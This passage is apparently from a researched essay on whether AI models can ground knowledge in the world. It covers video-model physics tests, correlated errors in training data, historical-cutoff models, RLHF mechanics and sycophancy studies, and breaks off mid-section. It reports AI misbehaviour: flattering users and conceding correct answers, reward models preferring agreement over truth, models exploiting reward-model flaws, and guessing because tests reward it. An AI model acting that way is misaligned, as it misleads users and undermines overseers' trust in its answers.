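They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation, with no practice in the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, succeeding in 0.7% of its attempts. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to obtain them. However, this experiment used all the recorded actions, along with notes on game events that served as rewards. The agent's actions were also checked only against the world model during training, so nothing would have corrected the agent if the world model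 was wrong.

Minecraft is a favourable case because the screen shows most of what determines the next frame, and the unlabelled videos showed the same game from the same viewpoint as the labelled ones. A hundred hours of action labels might help much less with ordinary web video. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues wrote that models trained on more varied video, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, could generate diverse scenes but still struggled with the precise physics of objects. Genie 3 offered only camera movements and a single button for interacting with things.

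### Familiar motion and unfamiliar speeds

A model might predict video well because it has learned physical laws, or because the test resembles its training data. To test which, Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) generated simple videos of moving balls and trained video models on them from scratch. In the easiest case, a ball moved at constant speed. The model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to continue the video.

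With three million training videos, the largest model tested in every scenario had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls whose sizes and speeds were within the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gave for the true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

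The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball turn around. A model trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave more weight to colour than to shape.

The model did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, and kept some combinations out of training. When they increased the training set from 6 combinations to 60, and from 600,000 videos to 6 million, the share of generated videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%. Because variety and quantity increased together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

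These videos followed the laws of motion exactly, so errors in the data cannot explain the failures. But videos of balls moving within one range of speeds don't logically determine what happens at other speeds. A person assumes that the same simple law still applies, and the models apparently did not learn to assume this. An experiment with faster balls would help, and so would a recording of someone else's experiment with them.

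### Whether generated videos obey physics

Commercial video generators train on far more varied material. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested them on 66 real scenes, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. The models received either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description, and had to generate the next five seconds. The score measured how closely the generated video matched the real one in where, when and how much things moved, and in its pixels. A score of 100 meant the generated video was as close to the real one as a second filming of the same scene.

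The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. The researchers found no significant relationship between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is weak evidence about its grasp of physics. Other mistakes were clearer failures of physics. When a burning match was lowered into a glass of water, one model made a candle appear, and the match lit it.

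Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in succession, each acting on the result of the one before. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box might rest just far enough onto a table to stay there in one picture, but sit a few millimetres further out and fall in the other. A model passes only if it generates the right outcome for both. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, and none exceeded 5.3% on the simulated pairs.

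The models could score below chance because they usually generated the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees that one is wrong. Luo and colleagues also moved objects in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point, and found that the video models changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on that one. By contrast, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model that answers questions about images in text, changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of those that didn't.

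The pictures therefore contained the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon answered 87.3% of the real pairs correctly in text, and 93.3% when it could write code to measure the picture. The best video model scored 31.3% on the same pairs. Drawing the result was part of the difficulty but not most of it, because Gemini Omni Flash's overall score rose from 18.3% to 73.7% when the prompt stated the correct outcome.

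A likely reason is that close calls are rare in ordinary video, so getting them wrong adds little to a generator's training loss. The comparison does not show that models learn physics better from text than from video, because the models that answered in text had also trained on images and differed from the video models in many other ways. It also does not test LeCun's proposal, since all 11 video models generate pictures.

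### What the camera does not record

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 suggest that a small amount of action data can help a model a lot when passive video already shows similar actions. V-JEPA 2's training videos showed arms picking things up, and Dreamer 4's showed Minecraft players breaking blocks. Footage of ordinary traffic on the bridge includes nothing like a crew removing a cable, so knowing which control removes the cable would not let a model predict what happens next.

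Video also leaves out causes that can't be seen. Kang and colleagues gave all their balls the same density, so a model could work out a ball's mass from its size. If some had been hollow, two identical-looking balls could have behaved differently in a collision, and no model could have predicted the difference from the opening frames. Similarly, a camera may not show a lorry's load or the rust inside a cable. A strain gauge could supply some of this information.

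More footage would help with some rare events. Heavy lorries and strong winds may each be common on film even if they seldom occur together, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to handle new combinations when their training data is varied enough. A gale stronger than any on record is harder to learn about from footage. Engineers can put a scale model of the bridge in a wind tunnel and increase the wind until the deck fails, recording a failure that years of filming the real bridge might never capture.

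## When errors in the training data limit generalisation

No document or video describes a gale stronger than any on record, so a model has to extrapolate to predict what such a gale would do to the bridge. This is a gap in the training data. With an error, the data cover the matter but are wrong. More documents of the same kind will correct for independent errors, such as one inspector's misread dial, but not for a systematic error like the handbook's wind speed. They will fill a gap only if somebody wrote about what was missing.

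### Errors that cancel and errors that spread

Suppose 101 inspectors answer a yes-or-no question about the bridge. Each has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of how the others answer. The chance that the majority is right is

P(at least 51 right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98,

summing over k from 51 to 101. With 1,001 inspectors, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion.

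Now suppose that 60 of the 101 inspectors copied their answer from the handbook, and the handbook is wrong. The other 41 each still have a 60% chance of being right, so about 25 inspectors are right and 76 are wrong. A reader who thinks all 101 worked independently will multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for each extra vote. The wrong answer has 51 more votes, so this reader will favour it by nearly a billion to one. Ten times as many reports in the same proportions would make the reader even more confident in the wrong answer.

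Partial copying also does a lot of damage. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average, n sources are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million documents are worth no more than ten independent ones, and the same limit applies to human raters who share a bias.

Neural networks can learn from data with many errors if the errors are independent and cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 10 of each 100 were right by chance. The right label then appeared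 about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times, a small difference but enough for a network to learn from when there is a lot of data.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this result. If each label is wrong with probability q, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the right label is the most common one as long as

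1 − q > q / (K − 1), or equivalently q < (K − 1)/K.

Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a threshold. For ten digits the threshold is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the experiment were wrong. But if every mislabelled 7 carried the label 1, the threshold would be only 50%.

Even when errors in the training data cancel out, the learner needs more data to compensate for them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured the effect of such errors using old books that software had transcribed from scans, garbling many letters. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on these transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Removing the garbled characters with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

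Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts. The more accurate software may therefore do more harm, because a model can learn to ignore garbled letters, which follow no pattern, much more easily than fluent sentences about events that came after the texts were written.

### What a model learns from contradictory answers

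Label noise is a simple case because each example has one label from a short list. In text, a wrong answer can take many forms. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when a corpus contradicts itself, using 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. After training small language models from scratch on these, Krestnikov calculated

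share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

The largest of four models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59% when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long. The smaller models scored below 50% even with random errors, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the corpus. So only the largest model mildly favoured correct solutions over random errors, and none of the models favoured them over errors that followed the false rule.

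A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have given a much better result: the largest model chose correctly 87% of the time. But a model can do well on this test without any preference for the truth, just by matching how often each answer appears in its training data. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct and the other half are divided among 12 different mistakes. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each mistake about 4%, so it chooses correctly in every comparison. For the same reason, a chatbot that always outputs its most probable answer can be right much more often than the documents it learned from, provided the documents that are wrong make different mistakes.

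Krestnikov also trained models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters and varied the method for choosing the wrong answers in the corpus. When the choice followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. In one exception, which Krestnikov cannot explain, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct share at 55.6%. In an earlier version of the work, Krestnikov attributed the preference for truth to compression, on the theory that consistent rules take less space to store than scattered mistakes, but two experiments designed to confirm the theory turned out to measure something else.

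These are small models that learned narrow kinds of mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Similar evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. The researchers chose many of the questions because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong, which exaggerates the failure rate. Developers have since trained models further to answer such questions truthfully. Still, the result fits the second premise of the argument for an external signal, that a learner reproduces the errors its sources share.

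### What ten checked facts are worth

A small number of checks can help a great deal when they show which sources to trust. Suppose a handbook is either 90% reliable or 40% reliable, and we measure ten of its claims ourselves. If nine turn out to be right and one wrong, the evidence favours the 90% hypothesis by

(0.9 / 0.4)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 246 to 1.

This is also the typical strength of the evidence. If the handbook really is 90% reliable, each check changes the logarithm of the odds by an average of

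0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.55.

Ten checks therefore add about 5.5, and e⁵·⁵ is roughly 250. If only seven of the ten claims checked out, the odds would be 1.35 to 1, but a 90% reliable handbook gets seven or fewer right only 7% of the time.

If a corpus contains a thousand sources that each make a thousand claims, checking ten claims per source covers 1% of the total. We could use the results to estimate how much to trust the other 99%. If we also know that 60 inspectors copied the handbook, we can use the checks on the handbook to help assess their reports too.

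Checking a sample of claims only works if the sample is representative. A handbook could be right about the tides, the bedrock and the steel but wrong about the wind, and ten checks that left out the wind would increase our confidence in the wrong wind figure. The checks must also be independent of the source. An answer key compiled from the handbook would confirm everything in it, including its errors, and even tests written by experts contain errors.

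A language model might be able to make this kind of inference during training. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning models on definitions of made-up names, each preceded by one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions, using both tags but no accompanying questions. When asked about the new names, the models relied more on definitions with the first tag. They had learned which tag was reliable and applied that pattern to claims that nothing in the data confirmed.

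In this experiment, the questions and answers served the same purpose as the ten checked facts, although they were also text. Gauge readings could serve that purpose in the bridge's corpus if training somehow rewarded the model for predicting them and the model connected them to the reports.

Real documents contain clues to their writers' reliability, even without reliability tags. Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn to recognise a truthful "persona", a cluster of features typical of writers who usually get things right. They found that before a model answered a question, a probe of its internal activity could predict whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions also made it more truthful on unrelated topics. Models trained on an artificial corpus of arithmetic extended truthfulness to new cases only if the writers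 in the corpus who were right about one thing tended to be right about others.

This is encouraging for a developer who can check only a few facts. It's less encouraging in our bridge example, because the engineers who copied the wrong wind speed are otherwise careful, well-informed writers. An anonymous letter from a sailor who measured the wind correctly might look much less trustworthy. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models faced with conflicting claims favoured formal, polished text. A model with that preference would favour the engineers' wind speed over the sailor's.

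### When a corpus can expose its own errors

Contradictions in a corpus sometimes reveal which sources are reliable even if nobody checks a single fact. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene worked out a method in 1979 for estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the true answers. A simple version needs three sources whose errors are independent and which are equally accurate on true and false claims. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of source i, and let

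cᵢⱼ = 2 × (share of claims on which i and j agree) − 1.

It follows that cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), and so

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, sources 1 and 3 on 58%, and sources 2 and 3 on 56%. Then c₁₂ is 0.48, c₁₃ is 0.16 and c₂₃ is 0.12, so (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and source 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for source 2 and 60% for source 3.

But in a second solution, the three sources are 10%, 20% and 40% accurate. They would agree exactly as often, because sources that are usually wrong about yes-or-no questions also tend to agree. We need some reason to think the sources are better than chance, and checking one claim from source 1 would provide a fair amount of evidence, at odds of nine to one.

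Copying is a more serious problem. If sources 1 and 2 both copy the handbook, they always agree, so c₁₂ is 1, and they agree with source 3 equally often. The formula then gives both of them an accuracy of 100%, however bad the handbook is. The method requires knowing that the sources are independent, which the pattern of agreement among three sources can't establish.

A false claim can also conflict with documents that never mention it. If the wind over the estuary regularly exceeds the handbook's maximum, the ferry company has probably cancelled crossings, and residents have probably made insurance claims for missing roof tiles. The people who recorded these events hadn't read the handbook, so they had no reason to repeat its error. A model that combined enough of their records could work out that the handbook was wrong.

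David Silver, Sutton's co-author, uses a thought experiment to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagines a language model built when everybody believed the Earth was flat. He argues that without any contact with reality, the model would keep describing the Earth as flat.

He is surely right about the model's ordinary answer. If every document that discusses the Earth's shape calls it flat, then "flat" is the continuation with the lowest loss. Whether the model could discover the mistake depends on what else its writers recorded. Suppose that at noon on midsummer's day a vertical stick casts no shadow in one city, while 800 kilometres to the north the sun is 7.2 degrees away from vertical. Someone who thinks the Earth is round and the sun very distant can calculate its circumference:

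800 × 360 / 7.2 = 40,000 kilometres.

A flat-Earther has an equally good explanation. If the Earth is flat and the sun is close, the same shadow puts the sun at a height of

800 / tan 7.2° ≈ 6,330 kilometres.

Measurements from these two cities can't distinguish between the theories. But suppose a merchant travels 4,000 kilometres north of the first city and measures the noon shadow of a one-metre stick on the same date. The shadow should be 73 centimetres long if the Earth is round, and 63 if it is flat with a nearby sun. If the merchant writes down 73, the corpus contains strong evidence against that flat-Earth theory, even if he believes the Earth is flat. If nobody has travelled that far, somebody will have to go and take the measurement.

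Training would still have to make the model use the measurement. One number in a travel diary has almost no effect on the training loss, and a model could memorise it without relating it to anything else. Even a model that had inferred the right geometry would predict that people write "flat". To get a different answer, a developer would have to reward the model for agreeing with measurements rather than with other writers. That reward would come from outside the corpus, but it could be small, and most of the measurements it relied on could be old.

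### Physics before relativity

Silver and Sutton make the same argument. They think systems trained on the expert answers of earlier centuries could not have moved beyond explanations based on spirits or Newtonian mechanics without experiments.

The failure of Newton's theory shows how much a written record can contribute. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. After that, anyone with access to a good library could have read about the discrepancy. Albert Einstein explained it in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, without needing to observe Mercury himself.

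But the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit didn't show what was wrong. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and there Newton's law was right but the record was missing a planet, Neptune. Le Verrier suspected that another unseen planet was disturbing Mercury, but astronomers searched with telescopes and never found it. So someone reading the record in 1900 could know that something was wrong without knowing whether to change the theory or look for a planet. Silver and Sutton are right that somebody had to make observations, but a theorist could use those observations after only reading about them.

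Levine and colleagues recall that Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Nobody has done this, but several groups have built models that could be used for similar tests. Many of these groups wanted to study forecasting, where a model that has already read about the outcome has an unfair advantage. Their models are in a similar position to the one in our example, whose last document dates from the day before the bridge opened.

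Levine and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They measured how hard nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were for it to predict, in bits per byte of text. The difficulty increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did a similar test with 2,344 events and a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Events after its cutoff were also harder for that model to predict. The modern model Llama 3.1 showed no such marked change, so the wording of the descriptions is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

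These results concern gaps in the training data, since no writer in 1913 could have reported the moon landing. A more useful test of Silver and Sutton's claim would use something that writers believed and got wrong, such as the ether that many physicists thought carried light. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model trained on text from before 1840. It also mentions a test closer to this one, in which other researchers studied whether a period model distinguishes real events from invented ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish before 1918.

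Talkie did show a limited ability to fill a gap in its training data. Levine and colleagues gave it a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had learned something about inverse operations from old text and could use it in an unfamiliar setting, though only after being given examples.

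The researchers also trained a modern counterpart on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the researchers suspect that poor transcriptions and the mix of subjects in old books account for much of the rest. The two models performed similarly on basic language comprehension and arithmetic.

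Using these models to test scientific discovery requires keeping later knowledge out of the corpus, which is hard. Old books come with modern introductions, and libraries misdate documents. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Training a model to hold a conversation can also let modern knowledge in. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during this training, and an earlier version of talkie ended up writing in listicles. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

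Another developer has tried to train a historical model to identify flaws in old physics. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer trained the model on text written before 1900, then used reinforcement learning on observations that contradict the physics of the time, such as evidence of radioactive decay. The model is meant to explain why that physics fails. This task is much easier than the one physicists faced around 1900, because whoever chose the observations already knew which ones mattered.

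### Training on generated or low-quality text

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, so a future corpus may contain errors from earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model trains only on the output of the one before, the models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare material. They called this model collapse.

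Suppose one bridge report in every thousand describes an unusual design, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand new reports. The chance that none of them mentions the design is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those reports will never learn about it. Otherwise, the design may disappear in a later round, and over enough rounds the total chance of losing it is 99.9%. This loss comes from repeated sampling, so it can happen even if none of the models makes a mistake.

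Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding in 2024 to an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, argued that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They proved that, in a simple linear model, test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value if new data are added to the old. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and image generators. Since developers usually keep their old data, the most dramatic version of model collapse seems avoidable.

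Keeping the original documents preserves the unusual bridge design, but also the handbook's incorrect wind speed. Generated text could also make this error look better supported. If a model generates a thousand summaries of the engineers' reports, the next model trains on a thousand more documents that repeat the wrong number without adding any evidence about the wind.

Training text can also do harm without being false. Shuo Xing and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, continued the training of four models on posts from the social network X. In one version of the experiment, they compared short, popular posts with longer, less popular ones. As the share of short, popular posts rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 74.9% to 57.2%, and the score on a test of handling long texts fell from 84.4% to 52.3%. The models often skipped steps in their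 reasoning. Further training on better data only partly reversed the decline.

Training a model only on social media posts for a while is an extreme case, because developers normally mix such posts with a great deal of other text. The popular posts may have contained few false statements about science. The models more likely picked up a habit of answering briefly, which would explain the missing steps. Testing the models' answers revealed this problem, but fact-checking the posts would not have.

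### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on a corpus with no errors can still make false statements. Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), using birthdays as an example. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about her, so it can know the date only if it has read it somewhere.

Kalai and colleagues' argument uses a statistical result from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a corpus appear there exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in a new sample of similar text will be missing from the corpus, because the number mentioned once indicates how many others the corpus just missed. A model that always gives a date will nearly always be wrong about the missing birthdays, so it will make errors on about 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues prove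 a similar bound for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training data, as pretraining encourages.

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, and a model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know". But tests usually give no credit for that answer. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then guessing a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the score for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests of language models reward it.

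"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. With t set at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 95% sure of a birthday expects to gain half a point by giving it, and one that is 80% sure expects to lose a point. The person marking the test needs to know the right dates, but the model can learn from the scores to decline questions about people whose birthdays it has never read.

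## What human feedback adds, and where raters fall short

In RLHF, human raters score a model's answers. Hassabis suggested in his 2024 interview with Patel that because raters are grounded people, their feedback is grounded too, and some of that grounding may reach the model.

### What a rater can pass on

The argument is that raters' experience of the world affects which answers they prefer, and RLHF changes the model to suit those preferences, so the world affects the model through the raters. This is clearly true of some ratings. For example, a rater who felt a bridge sway when she crossed it yesterday may mark down a report that calls it perfectly steady, and she would not have done so if the bridge had been steady.

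That is grounding as information, but it depends on what the rater knows about the matter at hand, and most raters have never been near the bridge. Let W be the true state of the bridge, B the rater's beliefs about it, and Y her choice between two answers. If the bridge can affect her choice only through her beliefs, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; B),

where I measures shared information in bits. Her choices can't carry more information about the bridge than her beliefs do. If she got her beliefs from the engineers' handbook, her ratings will pass on the handbook's wind speed.

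The argument also seems to prove too much, because grounded people wrote the corpus as well, so by the same reasoning pretraining had already supplied the grounding. Ratings must add something else, most plausibly feedback on the model's own answers. No document in the corpus corrects a mistake that the model has yet to make, but if the model invents a second bridge further up the estuary, a local rater can penalise the invention. RLHF therefore does provide a kind of correction, but it depends on the rater's opinion of the answer, and the rater may not have looked at the estuary.

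### From comparisons to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early version of the method. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.

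A reward model is usually itself a pretrained language model. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, developers remove the final layer, which would have predicted the next token, and add one that outputs a single number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

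Equal scores mean an even chance. A difference of 1 means that people choose a about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer a report that calls the bridge unsafe to one that calls it safe. The loss is lowest when the two scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, because σ(1.10) is 0.75. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. If both reports are false, the comparisons can therefore show which one people like better but give no sign that neither is true.

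The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. For a request x and an answer y, it tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without such a penalty, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a model may exploit flaws in the reward model and generate nonsense that scores well. The penalty also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

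With the reward fixed, the best possible result of this training is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

This has the form of Bayesian updating, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the earlier model gave "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, and the reward model scores "unsafe" higher by ln 3. If β is 0.5, the odds on "unsafe" rise by a factor of 3² = 9, making the two answers equally likely. If β is 0.25, the factor is 3⁴ = 81, and the probability of "unsafe" rises to 0.9.

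An answer that the earlier model would give once in a trillion attempts is still only a one-in-12-billion event after its odds rise by a factor of 81. In practice it gets no reward, because the model never produces it during training. This is the main reason to think that feedback mostly selects among things the model has already learned to write.

### How little the comparisons contain

A rough count of bits supports the same conclusion. If the contractors ranked nine answers to every request, which is a generous assumption, each ranking had 9! possible orders and carried at most log₂ 9! ≈ 18.5 bits. The 33,000 rankings would then carry about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Even at one bit per token, that corpus contained roughly half a million times as much information as the rankings.

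People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The models trained this way also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, though both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. The training very probably made the models use abilities they had already acquired from the corpus, since a few kilobytes of rankings can hardly have taught them to program.

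However, a small number of bits can matter a lot. Ten checked facts can settle whether to believe a handbook that makes a thousand claims, and a rater who knows which of two answers is true provides one such fact. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on questions about common misconceptions written by Stephanie Lin's team. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the request, the share of answers with invented material fell from 41% to 21%. These figures reflect training on written demonstrations as well as rankings. Summaries are also relatively easy for raters to check, because they have the source text in front of them.

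### Prejudgements and reported consequences

Silver and Sutton object that such ratings are prejudgements, made before the consequences are known, so the model can't discover strategies that raters underestimate. They write that relying on prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

A familiar method of repairing a bridge cable might fail in 1 case in 20 and a new one in 1 case in 100, yet 80% of the engineers who read the two proposals might prefer the familiar one. A reward model trained on their preferences would score the familiar method higher by ln 4, and training would push the language model towards the worse repair. Asking ten times as many engineers would only make the 80% estimate more precise. If crews used both methods and counted the failures, a reward based on those counts would be higher for the new method.

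The ceiling is probably higher than this example suggests, because people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Hassabis told Patel that he could never have found Garry Kasparov's chess moves but could understand them once Kasparov explained them. Raters' independent mistakes also tend to cancel out, leaving only the mistakes they share.

Silver and Sutton count people's reports of consequences, such as whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurt, as signals from the environment. They compare this to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though much of that experience is with people. They also suggest combining human feedback with measurements, so that a little feedback could direct a lot of learning. If a user asks for help getting fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's later satisfaction could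 adjust how much each one counts.

But people notice only some consequences. Someone who enjoyed a cake can't tell that evening whether the eggs were bad, and a driver who crossed a bridge smoothly may have passed under a cracked cable. A person's report of a consequence is good evidence about what she noticed, which may be mainly her own reaction.

### When raters reward agreement

People immediately notice the pleasure of hearing that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers expressed doubt about an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer,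 accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a simple statistical model to predict people's choices from those descriptions. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

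Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a helpful correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they erred because they couldn't tell which answer was right, not because an answer flattered them.

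Another experiment supports the idea that feedback selects among answers a model can already write. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the kept answers were sycophantic. A judge that always favoured the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model wrote at least one truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

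In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

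The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people who had asked the questions and read the answers. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, so a thumbs-up is arguably a measured consequence by their definition. But it measures how the user felt on reading the advice, before following it. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The final checks had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI went with their judgement even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

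### How much of this comes from the ratings

More recent work casts doubt on the idea that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after fine-tuning on demonstrations as they were at the end of training. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

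In one test of factual accuracy, the researchers asked the models questions about mathematics and medicine, then argued against the correct answers. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

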